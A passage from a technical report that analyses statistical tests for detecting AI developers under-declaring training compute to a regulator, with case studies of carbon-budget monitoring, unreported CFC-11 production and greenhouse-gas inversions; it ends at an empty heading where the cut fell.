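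In one version, the i-th report contributes its rank multiplied by √[6/((2i + 1)(i + 1))], counted here as positive for a shortfall. The six low reports in the invented series at the start had residuals of −0.22, −0.15, −0.25, −0.11, −0.24 and −0.21. Their ranks on arrival are 1, 1, 3, 1, 4 and 3, so they contribute 1.00, 0.63, 1.39, 0.37, 1.21 and 0.77. After subtracting an allowance of 0.25 for each report, the sum is 3.9. Lombard and van Zyl's boundary for an average of 500 reports between false alarms is 7.25, so six shortfalls in a row bring the sum only a little over halfway to the boundary.

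In their simulations, this CUSUM performed much like one for normal data with a known spread if the shift came after about 50 observations, but a developer might take 25 years to make that many declarations. It took substantially longer to detect a shift that was present from the start.

The method also requires the regulator to know the median of honest residuals, whether zero or another value, although it does not require σ. Other self-starting CUSUMs do not need this median because they treat the current state of the process as normal. They can detect a developer that changes its behaviour, but not one that has under-declared since its first report.

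A self-starting chart can also include false reports in its baseline. A simple version compares each residual with the average of all earlier ones. If a developer makes n₀ honest declarations and then lowers its residuals by δ, the next residual after j false reports differs from the running average by only δ × n₀/(n₀ + j). After six honest and six false reports, the difference is only δ/2. The regulator can prevent this by freezing the baseline, but it must then rely again on a fixed average of six reports.

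### Why a constant shortfall looks like a biased estimate

Suppose now that the regulator has no reports that it knows to be honest. Write b for a constant offset that errors in the independent estimates add to every residual. If the developer always leaves out a fraction m, then

r_t = ln(1 − m) + b + u_t

where u_t is the random error, correlated or not. The residuals depend on m and b only through the sum ln(1 − m) + b.

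In a hypothetical example, one developer leaves 20 per cent of its training compute out of every report, and the regulator's estimates of that compute are right on average. Another developer declares everything, but the regulator overestimates its compute by 25 per cent each time. The constant part of the residual is ln(0.8) = −0.223 for the first and −ln(1.25) = −0.223 for the second. If the random errors have the same joint distribution, every possible series of residuals is as probable for one developer as for the other.

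Any test turns a series of residuals into a decision. The two developers produce each series with the same probability, so they face the same probability of an alarm after any number of reports. A test that catches the first developer 90 per cent of the time will also flag the second 90 per cent of the time. This holds for SPRTs, CUSUMs, self-starting methods and any other test of the residuals.

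Bennedsen's monitor for carbon emissions partly avoids the problem by assuming that past reports were honest. It tests for a break in a series that has averaged close to zero since 1959, and assumes that any under-reporting begins later. Bennedsen notes that an alarm could also come from biases in the models that estimate emissions from land use and the carbon that land and oceans absorb. For compute, a change of chip or training method could similarly shift b while a regulator is looking for a change in behaviour.

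Comparing developers helps correct for shared errors. If the regulator overestimates the efficiency of a widely used chip, the residuals for all models trained on it will be too low, and so will the average across developers. Subtracting that average removes the shared error but leaves errors specific to one developer's hardware or software. It also removes any under-declaration common to all developers, for instance because the industry has settled on a generous reading of the counting rules.

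### The smallest omission that a regulator can detect

A regulator usually knows something about the size of b. It may have tested its estimation method on models whose training compute it could verify, or it may know how far the efficiency of chips differs between companies. Suppose that this knowledge amounts to a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b. In a long series of n reports, the variance of the average residual is then approximately

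σ_b² + (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

More reports shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first unchanged. With unlimited reports, the regulator knows the sum of the shortfall and the offset exactly, but not how to divide it between them. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, it can flag only averages below −1.645σ_b. To catch an under-declaring developer 90 per cent of the time, the shift must exceed that limit by a further 1.282σ_b. The smallest detectable shift is therefore

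δ_min = (1.645 + 1.282) × σ_b ≈ 2.93σ_b

The corresponding under-declaration fraction is m = 1 − exp(−2.93σ_b), which is about 25 per cent at σ_b = 0.1 and 44 per cent at σ_b = 0.2. The next table adds the effect of few reports, for σ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5. Each entry is the smallest omitted share of training compute that the regulator would detect 90 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

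| Systematic error (σ_b) | 6 reports | 16 reports | Unlimited reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 42% | 31% | no minimum |
| 0.05 | 43% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 44% |

With six reports, random error and correlation limit detection most, and the regulator cannot reliably detect an omission smaller than 42 per cent even with a perfect baseline. By 16 reports, a systematic error of 0.2 matters more than everything else. The regulator can detect the 20 per cent omission in the base example only if σ_b is below 0.076, which means its method must be right to within about 8 per cent for a typical developer.

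If the regulator ignores σ_b, its false-alarm rate rises with the number of reports. For independent reports with σ = 0.3 and σ_b = 0.1, a test designed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a true rate of 16 per cent with 16 reports and 32 per cent with 100. The rate approaches 50 per cent as reports accumulate, because the test eventually flags every honest developer whose offset is negative.

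Even the corrected 5 per cent is an average over developers. An honest developer with an offset of −2σ_b will almost certainly be flagged once it has made enough declarations, and further reports will strengthen the false finding. Only evidence from outside the residuals, such as an audit of one training run or a test of the developer's chips, can show that the estimate was wrong.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

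Anytime-valid tests, a more recent family of methods, solve several of the other problems in this section. They use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the developer is honest, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever the regulator chooses to stop, even if that choice depends on the reports so far.

This is like a series of bets against the developer's honesty. The regulator starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each report, at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if the developer is honest. By Ville's inequality, the regulator then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units against an honest developer. If it raises an alarm only at 20 units, it can check after every report, pause for a year or continue past a planned deadline, and still keep its false-alarm probability at or below 5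 per cent.

Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process when the regulator knows the honest distribution. In the first worked series of the previous section, the logarithm of the ratio reached 3.03 at report 11, so the ratio itself was about 21. An e-process test would have raised an alarm at the same report as the SPRT. Unlike the SPRT, an e-process test has no lower boundary at which it must accept the developer as honest, so the regulator can run it indefinitely.

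Averages of e-processes are also e-processes, which helps when the size of the omission is unknown. The regulator can split its money equally between bets on omissions of 20 and 40 per cent. If the true figure is 20 per cent, splitting the money reduces the evidence by at most a factor of two compared with betting it all on 20 per cent. In the base example, about two and a half extra reports would make up for that reduction.

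A simple bet also works when the spread σ is unknown. If honest residuals are as likely to be positive as negative, the regulator can multiply its money by 1.5 after each negative residual and by 0.5 after each positive one. If the developer is honest, the money stays the same on average, whatever σ is. The six negative residuals in the invented series would turn one unit into 11.4, and two more would take it past 20. Against a developer that leaves out 20 per cent, this bet needs about 19 reports to reach 20 units, while the likelihood ratio, which requires knowing σ, needs about 11.

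When reports are correlated, the odds of each bet must be fair given all earlier reports. An honest developer with φ = 0.5 is more likely to produce a low residual after another low one, so the simple bet on signs is no longer fair. If φ is known, the regulator can bet on prediction errors instead. If φ and σ are both unknown, it can divide the probability of the data under the model of under-reporting it suspects by their probability under the best-fitting honest model. It must choose the suspected model for each report before seeing that report. The resulting ratio never exceeds the likelihood ratio against the true honest model, so the test stays valid. With few reports the test may be very conservative, because a flexible honest model can fit a short run of low residuals as strong correlation.

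An e-detector extends the method to under-declaration that starts at an unknown date. The regulator starts a new e-process at each report and adds up the values of all those still running. If the developer is honest, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, so the total after t reports has an expected value of at most t. If the regulator raises an alarm when the total reaches 335, the average run length under honest reporting must be at least 335 reports.

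Taking the largest e-process instead of the sum gives the same guarantee. When the e-processes are likelihood ratios, this version is a CUSUM with a higher boundary. It detects a shift of one standard deviation three or four reports later than the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4, which has the same run length of 335 but relies on an exact model.

None of this removes a constant bias. To protect honest developers against any offset b, the regulator has to include every value of b in the null hypothesis of honest reporting. The null then covers the residuals of a developer that leaves out a fifth of its compute, so the expected value of the e-process stays at or below 1 for that developer too.

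If the regulator assumes a normal distribution for b, the evidence can grow only up to a limit. With unlimited reports and a typical offset of zero, the likelihood ratio for an omission of fraction m settles at exp(δ²/2σ_b²). For an omission of 20 per cent, that is about 12 at σ_b = 0.1 and less than 2 at σ_b = 0.2. The ratio would normally never reach 20, however long the developer kept under-declaring.

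A regulator could instead assume a limit on the error in its estimates, for example that they are never wrong by more than 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, and bet only on averages below −0.1. This protects every honest developer within the limit, even one with an offset of −0.1. But a dishonest developer might have an offset of +0.1, so the regulator can be sure of eventual detection only if under-reporting shifts the average by more than 0.2, an omission of more than 18 per cent.

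## Simulation evidence: a monitor for reported carbon dioxide emissions

Governments report their own carbon dioxide emissions, and outsiders can check the figures only against an uncertain estimate. Bennedsen designed a sequential test for this situation and published it in *Climatic Change* in 2021. The test is a CUSUM, not Wald's SPRT, so it never accepts the reports as honest. It also tests only the world total, so an alarm cannot show which country under-reported.

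### The carbon budget as an independent estimate

Carbon released by burning fuel and clearing land ends up in the atmosphere, in the oceans, or in plants and soils. If every measurement were perfect, emissions would equal the sum of what these three took up. The gap between them is the budget imbalance:

imbalance = fossil emissions + land-use emissions − atmospheric growth − ocean uptake − land uptake

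The Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, publishes a new edition of these figures each year. The estimates of fossil emissions come mainly from the energy statistics that countries send to the United Nations. Monitoring stations measure the growth of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Models supply most of the other figures, and the 2020 edition averaged 17 models to estimate land uptake.

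Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives the following values for 2023, in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC). The last subtracted term is the carbon dioxide that cement reabsorbs, which recent editions list separately.

10.40 + 1.30 − 5.73 − 3.28 − 2.02 − 0.23 = 0.44

The imbalance corresponds to the residual for compute declarations, but it is a difference in tonnes rather than in logarithms. If countries under-report, the imbalance falls by the amount they leave out.

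This works only if scientists estimate the uptake without using reported emissions. Suppose the world emits 10 GtC, of which 5 stay in the atmosphere and 5 go into land and oceans, but countries report only 9. An independent estimate of the uptake will be close to 5, and the imbalance will be about −1. But if scientists calculate the uptake by subtracting atmospheric growth from reported emissions, they get 4, and the imbalance is zero even though 1 GtC went unreported. Bennedsen therefore excludes estimates from atmospheric inversions, which infer uptake from patterns of carbon dioxide in the air and often take reported emissions as an input. A regulator would make the same mistake if it estimated training compute from a chip efficiency that the developer had chosen to fit its declaration.

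Reported emissions can also influence the estimates indirectly. *Auditing the Global Carbon Budget* (Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman, 2026) describes a recent reanalysis in which Pierre Friedlingstein and colleagues evaluated a set of corrections by their effect on the imbalance. If scientists prefer corrections that bring the imbalance closer to zero, they may gradually remove the evidence of under-reporting.

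### What sixty years of data look like

In the 2020 edition, which covers 1959 to 2019, the imbalance averages −0.01 GtC a year, with a standard deviation of 0.77 GtC. High years tend to follow high years. Bennedsen fitted a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.35 and fresh errors with a standard deviation of σ = 0.72 GtC. (In the base example for compute, σ is the standard deviation of the residuals themselves.) The fresh errors passed tests for normality and showed almost no remaining correlation.

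These conditions are much better than a compute regulator could expect. The imbalance has a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of 2019 fossil emissions, while the base example for compute assumes a spread of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. Bennedsen also had 61 yearly observations for estimating the baseline.

### Why revised data rule out a standard CUSUM

A standard CUSUM would add up the imbalances themselves and compare the total with a boundary scaled to their long-run variance. But each new edition of the data also revises old years, because countries correct their energy statistics and scientists add, drop or improve models. Between the 2017 and 2020 editions, the estimate of φ fell from 0.44 to 0.35 and the estimate of σ fell from 0.77 to 0.72, so a boundary scaled to the 2017 edition would be about 24 per cent higher than one scaled to the 2020 edition. A total that combines figures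 from several editions has no single long-run variance, so it has no correct boundary.

Bennedsen's solution is to put every year on the same scale before adding it. When a new edition appears, the user refits the model to its figures for the years up to 2019 and calculates one prediction error, for the latest year only:

error = (latest imbalance − φ × previous imbalance) / σ

If the latest imbalance is −0.90 and the previous one was −0.40, the error is (−0.90 + 0.14)/0.72 = −1.06. As long as reporting is honest and the model is right, each error is approximately a standard normal variable, whatever values φ and σ have in that edition. The user adds each error to a running total and leaves that error unchanged when later editions revise the same year. As in the previous section, the prediction absorbs part of any lasting shortfall. At φ = 0.35, about 65 per cent of the shortfall remains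 in the errors.

After t years of honest reporting, the total has a standard deviation of about √t, so Bennedsen uses a boundary of −c√t. To find c for a monitoring period of 30 years, he simulated 100,000 series of 30 independent normal errors and recorded the largest multiple of √t that each total reached. Five per cent of the series passed 2.45, so c is 2.45 for a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent. It is 2.14 for 10 per cent and 1.44 for 32 per cent. A single test would need a c of only 1.645 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but repeating it every year for 30 years would produce a false alarm about a quarter of the time. The square-root boundary also requires an end date, because if monitoring continued forever, the total would eventually cross any multiple of √t even with honest reporting.

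Unlike Page's CUSUM, this total does not reset at zero, so a few years of positive errors can delay the detection of later under-reporting.

### False alarms in the simulations

Bennedsen tested the procedure on simulated imbalances, using φ and σ from the 2020 edition and running each set-up 10,000 times. When all reports were honest, the monitor raised an alarm within 30 years at the following rates.

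| Years of honest history | Intended rate 5% | Intended rate 10% | Intended rate 32% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 8% | 14% | 36% |
| 60 | 7% | 12% | 34% |
| 120 | 6% | 11% | 32% |

The rates exceed the intended ones because the user must estimate φ and σ from a limited history. The excess is small with 60 years of history, which is close to the actual length of the record. Letting φ and σ change at random from one edition to the next made little difference.

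However, every simulation assumed that imbalances average zero when emissions are reported honestly. The simulated revisions changed individual years and, in one version, the amount of noise, but never the average. The false-alarm rates therefore do not account for a systematic error in the uptake estimates.

### How long detection takes

To simulate under-reporting, Bennedsen assumed that countries report emissions falling by 6.92 per cent a year, roughly in line with the Paris Agreement, but that countries responsible for a fraction m of 2019 emissions actually make no cuts. Elsewhere in this report, m is instead the share left out of a declaration. At m = 0.20, the reports omit 1.5 per cent of true emissions in the first year. This share grows as reported emissions fall, reaching about 60 per cent by year 30.

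The next table follows from these assumptions for m = 0.20. The expected total is the average across many possible series, and the totals for individual series would vary widely around it.

| Year | Reported (GtC) | True (GtC) | Share left out | Expected total | Boundary (5%) | Boundary (32%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.26 | 9.40 | 1.5% | −0.19 | −2.45 | −1.44 |
| 5 | 6.95 | 7.55 | 8% | −1.99 | −5.49 | −3.22 |
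| 8 | 5.60 | 6.47 | 13% | −4.24 | −6.94 | −4.07 |
| 10 | 4.86 | 5.87 | 17% | −6.09 | −7.76 | −4.55 |
| 13 | 3.92 | 5.12 | 24% | −9.29 | −8.85 | −5.19 |

The expected total crosses the looser boundary in year 8 and the stricter one in year 13. These times are close to the average detection times in the simulations at m = 0.20, which were 7 years with an intended false-alarm rate of 32 per cent and 12 years with a rate of 5 per cent. At m = 0.30 the averages were 5 and 10 years. Detection took slightly longer when reported emissions fell by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

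These averages count only the runs in which the monitor raised an alarm within 30 years. This matters little when m is 0.10 or more, because almost all of those runs produced an alarm in that time. For smaller values of m, the true average wait is longer than the reported one because the runs without an alarm are left out. Bennedsen (2019) first presented the idea at a conference, in *Monitoring the Global Carbon Budget*, and claimed that the monitor would eventually detect any misreporting with probability one. The simulations show that eventual detection guarantees little about detection within a fixed period.

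Early alarms that occur by chance also shorten the average detection times. With the looser boundary, the probability of an alarm in the first year is 7.5 per cent when reporting is honest and 10.6 per cent at m = 0.20, so most first-year detections at that level would have happened without any under-reporting.

Under-reporting in the simulations always begins in the first monitored year, which favours the monitor. If the same growing gap opens after ten years of honest reporting, the 5 per cent boundary has already moved further out, so the expected total takes 16 years of under-reporting to cross it instead of 13.

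Making the data more precise would help more than making them less correlated. Halving σ greatly improved detection in the simulations, while halving φ improved it only slightly.

### Is that fast enough for the five-yearly stocktake?

Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. *Designing a sequential testing procedure for verifying global CO2 emissions* (Bennedsen, 2020), an early version of the paper, states that a suitably designed test can detect under-reporting fast enough to inform these reviews. The published article makes the same claim for moderate and large under-reporting but says that small amounts will probably take too long to detect.

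With an intended false-alarm rate of 32 per cent, the average detection time falls below five years once m reaches about 0.35. With an intended rate of 5 per cent, detection at m = 0.20 or 0.30 takes 10 to 12 years on average, so the result arrives around the second stocktake or later. The emissions data also appear about a year late.

Bennedsen defends the 32 per cent level by noting that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an event "unlikely" if its probability is below 33 per cent, but he acknowledges that this level makes false alarms common. An alarm at this level is therefore weak evidence of under-reporting. In the simulations with 60 years of history, the actual false-alarm rate was 34 per cent, so even if the monitor always caught real under-reporting, an alarm would only multiply the odds of it by about three. Someone who had put the probability at 10 per cent would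 raise it to about 25 per cent. Under the same assumption, an alarm from the stricter boundary, which had an actual false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, would raise it from 10 to about 61 per cent.

A better boundary could not solve this problem, because the first five years contain too little information. An analyst who knew m, the start date, φ and σ exactly could apply the most powerful possible test once, after five years. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, that test would detect m = 0.20 only about 24 per cent of the time and m = 0.35 about half the time. If applied after ten years instead, it would detect m = 0.20 about 67 per cent of the time.

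The claim is more reasonable if an alarm only prompts further investigation. Bennedsen recommends that scientists examine every series in the budget after an alarm, and that they use the monitor alongside satellite measurements and expert reviews of national reports. A false alarm then creates some extra work but does not lead directly to an accusation.

### Tests on the historical record

Bennedsen used two conventional tests on the four editions from 2017 to 2020 to check the assumption that past reports were honest. One tested whether the average imbalance over the whole period differed from zero, and the other looked for a negative shift that began at an unknown date. Neither test found evidence of under-reporting in any edition.

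He then lowered the fossil emissions in the data by 5 or 10 per cent and reran the tests to find out what they could have detected. The table shows how many of the four editions gave a significant result at the 5 per cent level.

| Under-reporting begins | 5% left out | 10% left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1959 (whole period) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1988 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 2003 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

These results are closer to the problem of compute declarations than the simulations are, because the share left out stays constant. In every edition, about 30 years of yearly reports were enough to reveal a 10 per cent omission. With 14 to 17 years, three of the four editions gave no significant result.

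The number of successes also depends on the edition. Leaving out 5 per cent over the whole period lowers the average imbalance by about 0.30 GtC. The average in the unaltered data varied by 0.18 GtC between editions, which is enough to turn a significant result into an insignificant one.

### The monitor since 2021

Bennedsen has updated the test on a web page, *Monitoring global CO2 emissions*, using the editions from 2021 to 2024. The total did not cross the boundary in any of the four years. As of January 2026, the page had no update for the 2025 edition.

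Four years without an alarm are weak evidence of honest reporting. Even at m = 0.20, the expected total in the simulated scenario is only −1.4 after four years, while the 5 per cent boundary is −4.91. Actual reports also did not follow the scenario, since reported fossil emissions rose from 9.6 GtC in 2020 to 10.5 GtC in 2024.

The 2025 edition then changed the baseline. Bennedsen and colleagues compared all nine editions from 2017 to 2025 over their shared years, 1959 to 2016. In the first eight, the average imbalance stayed within 0.17 GtC of zero. In the 2025 edition it jumped from +0.05 GtC to +0.61 GtC, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero even after a correction for correlation.

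The largest cause was a correction to land uptake. The vegetation models had calculated uptake as if land that is now cropland or pasture still had its pre-industrial vegetation, which absorbs more carbon. Correcting this lowered estimated land uptake by 0.40 GtC a year. Dropping one of the land-use models added about 0.20 GtC a year to the imbalance, and corrections that raised estimated ocean uptake offset part of the increase. Each change had its own scientific justification, which did not rely on the imbalance.

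Bennedsen and colleagues point out that errors in different parts of the budget may have cancelled out in the earlier editions, so an average near zero never proved that reported emissions were complete. A revision of this size could also hide a great deal of under-reporting, because it raised the average imbalance by 0.56 GtC, nearly as much as omitting 10 per cent of fossil emissions throughout the period would lower it.

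Recent years changed as well, as the imbalances in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2024* and its 2025 counterpart show.

| Year | 2024 edition (GtC) | 2025 edition (GtC) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | −0.51 | +0.32 |
| 2021 | −0.73 | +0.33 |
| 2022 | −0.34 | +0.24 |
| 2023 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| 2024 | – | −1.69 |

With φ = 0.35 and σ = 0.72, the prediction errors for 2020 to 2023 add up to −1.3 in the 2024 edition and +1.3 in the 2025 edition. Bennedsen's total would not show this change, because it keeps the error first calculated for each year. Later revisions therefore cannot alter the total, even when they correct earlier mistakes.

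The figure for 2024 would move the monitor sharply towards an alarm. Refitting the model to the 2025 edition for 1959 to 2019 gives φ of about 0.55 and σ of about 0.75. φ is higher largely because the model assumes an average of zero, so a constant surplus appears as persistence. With these values, the prediction error for 2024 is about −2.6, which on its own would have crossed the 5 per cent boundary in the first year of monitoring. In the fifth year, the total crosses that boundary only if the earlier errors add up to −2.9 or less, but crosses the 32 per cent boundary if they add up to about −0.7 or less.

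The negative imbalance in 2024 is more plausibly due to natural causes than to sudden under-reporting. Atmospheric carbon dioxide grew by 7.9 GtC that year, the most in any year on record, after the El Niño of 2023–24 had weakened land uptake. If the models underestimated that weakening, the imbalance would be negative even if emissions were reported accurately. The imbalance was also strongly negative in 1998, at −1.45, after another strong El Niño.

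Bennedsen and colleagues show that adding a constant to the budget equation greatly improves the fit of a larger carbon-cycle model to the 2025 edition, although the earlier editions did not need one. The monitor could similarly measure deviations from the new long-run average instead of from zero. But the imbalance in the 2025 edition averages about +0.63 GtC up to 2014 and only +0.02 GtC from 2015 to 2024. With the pre-2015 average as the baseline, those last ten years look as if countries had left out about 6 per cent of fossil emissions, whereas a baseline of zero gives no sign of under-reporting.

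The revisions are continuing. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the edition published in November 2026 raises past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (about 0.08 GtC) a year, largely because scientists now think cement reabsorbs less. On its own, this revision would raise the imbalance in past years by the same amount.

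## Observed evidence: national emission reports compared with measurements

Bennedsen's monitor raised no alarm in the four years for which he has published results, so it has not yet caught a false report. The clearest known case of persistent under-reporting of emissions involves a different gas, CFC-11. For several years, factories made large quantities of it that no government reported. Scientists discovered this by measuring the air, without using a sequential test.

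### How scientists found unreported CFC-11

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end its production by 2010. Reported production was close to zero from 2006 onward. Emissions continued because old foam and equipment, which still held about 1,420 gigagrams (1.42 million tonnes) of the gas in 2008, leak it slowly. As this stock (the "bank") empties, emissions should fall and the amount in the air should decline faster.

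Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported the opposite. The concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They converted concentrations into emissions with a simple model of the atmosphere, which calculates how much new gas must have entered the air each year, given how fast the stratosphere destroys it. Emissions averaged 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 from 2014 to 2016. The increase was 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about 25 per cent. (The error ranges here are one standard deviation.)

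Several observations pointed to new emissions as a cause of the slower decline in CFC-11. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 was now also rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a pattern absent before 2013. The decline could also have slowed because the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11 or because winds were moving the gas differently, but detailed simulations suggested that such changes might explain only up to half of the calculated increase in emissions.

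Montzka and colleagues also considered whether the extra gas could come from the bank. If reported production was accurate, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

### From a global anomaly to eastern China

Global averages could not identify the country responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which both receive air from China. It traced polluted air back along the winds and estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

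Other investigators provided evidence on the ground. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11. *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, from HVAC&R News, reports that China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties.

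Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated that global emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams in one year, to 52 ± 10 in 2019. Emissions from eastern China fell back to 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams, compared with 7.2 ± 1.5 in 2008–2012. This regional decline explains 60 ± 30 per cent of the global one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Reported production is already close to zero |
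| 2010 | Deadline for ending production worldwide |
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise |
| November 2017 | Scientists submit the first paper |
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes it |
| 2019 | A second paper traces much of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Global emissions return to their level before the rise |

Publication therefore came about five years after the rise began, and emissions were back to normal about a year later. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls the episode the "first known substantive violation" of the Montreal Protocol.

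The size of the violation remains uncertain, because most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam that will release it over decades. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions in 2014–2018 exceeded expectations by 17 to 37 gigagrams a year, which implies unreported production of 25 to 100 gigagrams a year. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts by comparison. According to NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two global measurement networks, the 2022 international ozone assessment identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. The measurements were strong evidence that someone had broken the rules, but they did not identify who produced much of the gas.

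### Would a CUSUM have been faster?

A rough calculation suggests that a sequential test could have detected the increase in its second year. The calculation takes the 2002–2012 average of 54 gigagrams as the baseline and assumes a random error of 3 gigagrams in each annual estimate, at the upper end of the published range. An estimate of 67 gigagrams is 4.3 standard deviations above that baseline, so a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would rise by about 3.8 a year and cross its boundary with the second estimate.

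If the higher emissions started in 2014, the CUSUM alarm would have come with the estimate for 2015. Scientists could calculate that estimate from mid-2016, since each year's estimate requires measurements up to the middle of the next year. If they had first removed half of the increase as a possible effect of winds, the alarm would have come a year later, in mid-2017. The paper went to the journal in November 2017, so a CUSUM might have saved between a few months and a year and a half.

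In practice it would probably have saved less. The team was already presenting the slower decline at scientific meetings in 2016, and asking in the title whether the cause was a problem with the ozone layer's recovery or variation in how the atmosphere moves and destroys the gas. An alarm could not have answered that question, which required simulations, measurements of other gases and data from particular places.

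A CUSUM could also have raised an alarm too early. Before 2012, scientists expected emissions to fall as the bank emptied, but the simple model showed them staying level. If a monitor had expected a fall of 2 per cent a year from 2002 while the estimates remained at 54 gigagrams, a CUSUM with the same boundary and error would have raised an alarm with the estimate for 2008. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues corrected the estimates for atmospheric changes and found that emissions had fallen by about 2 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012. Part of the earlier discrepancy came from a disturbance in the stratosphere between 2000 and 2006. An accusation based on the 2008 alarm would therefore have rested largely on an error in the independent estimate.

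The later increase resembles the base example for compute declarations in the size of the shortfall. If reports and expected leakage accounted for 54 of 67 gigagrams, they left out 19 per cent of emissions, a residual of −0.22. But a random error of 3 gigagrams is only about 5.5 per cent of the baseline, whereas the base example assumes σ = 0.3. Since the evidence in each report depends on the square of δ/σ, one annual CFC-11 estimate provided about 27 times as much evidence as one compute declaration would.

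The excess was also easier to detect because it began partway through the record. The error on total emissions in 2019 is 10 gigagrams, mainly because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. Most of that error is the same from one year to the next, so it cancels when scientists calculate a change. If secret production had added 13 gigagrams to emissions every year since measurements began, the excess would have been only 1.3 times the error in the total, and scientists could have attributed it to a wrong estimate of the lifetime.

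### What atmospheric inversions find for greenhouse gases

For the main greenhouse gases, scientists can compare national reports with estimates from atmospheric inversions. An inversion starts with a first guess, called a prior, of emissions in each region. It uses a model of the winds to predict concentrations at monitoring stations or along satellite tracks, then adjusts the emissions until the predictions fit the measurements. The international guidelines for national reports encourage these checks but do not require them. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia are among the few countries that make them.

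Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, compared national reports with 22 global inversions, nine for carbon dioxide, nine for methane and four for nitrous oxide. Because there were so few models for each gas, they used the range from the lowest to the highest result as the error range.

The clearest gaps for carbon dioxide concern land rather than fuel. Inversions, both those based on satellite data and those based on air samples, indicate that managed land in Russia and Canada has recently absorbed more carbon than the two governments reported. Russia reported that this absorption was increasing, while Canada reported that it was decreasing. If the inversions are right, both governments overstated their net emissions, which is the opposite of what a country hiding emissions would do.

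The inversions show methane emissions from human activity rising rapidly in developing countries, though their agreement with the national reports varies. In developed countries these emissions were stable or declining slowly. Natural sources such as wetlands and soils also release methane and nitrous oxide, so scientists must separate natural from human emissions before they can compare an inversion with a national report.

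A sequential test of individual countries would also have had few reports to use. Developed countries report every year, with a delay of about a year and a half. Developing countries have submitted full national communications roughly every four years and, since 2014, shorter updates every two years, and their reporting was due to become more regular in 2024. Each annual submission from a developed country also contains the complete series back to 1990. Successive submissions therefore cover almost all the same years, so a regulator cannot count them as independent evidence.

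### Why a gap does not prove misreporting

Countries report the carbon dioxide that managed land absorbs or releases, while an inversion covers all exchanges between land and air. Deng and colleagues therefore exclude intact forests, but they acknowledge that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary because many countries do not publish maps of their managed land. They also adjust for carbon that leaves a country in rivers, crops and wood. An error in any of these steps would create a gap between the report and the inversion even if the country had followed the reporting rules.

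An inversion's results also depend on its prior, the emissions inventory it starts from. For methane from fossil fuels, most of the inversions started from one global inventory, EDGAR, but the researchers also compared them with runs that started from another, GAINS, which gives higher fossil emissions in the United States and a faster increase there. Earlier work had shown that methane inversions stay close to their priors, so a gap between reported and estimated emissions may reflect the choice of inventory as much as the measurements. Some inversions estimate only total emissions at each location, and the researchers divided those totals between sources in the same proportions as in the prior.

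The carbon dioxide comparison cannot test fossil emissions because it treats them as known. It subtracts 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon in fossil emissions for 2021 from the total, using figures that rely partly on countries' own reports. Any fossil emissions that a country leaves out therefore look like a weaker land sink. Bennedsen excluded inversions from his monitor because of this circularity.

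Some gases may also form in the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel is studying a global gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Its assessment (UNEP, 2026) covers regional emissions and the possibility that other chemicals turn into HFC-23 in the air. Any HFC-23 formed that way would add to the gap even though no factory released it.

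### China's coal revision

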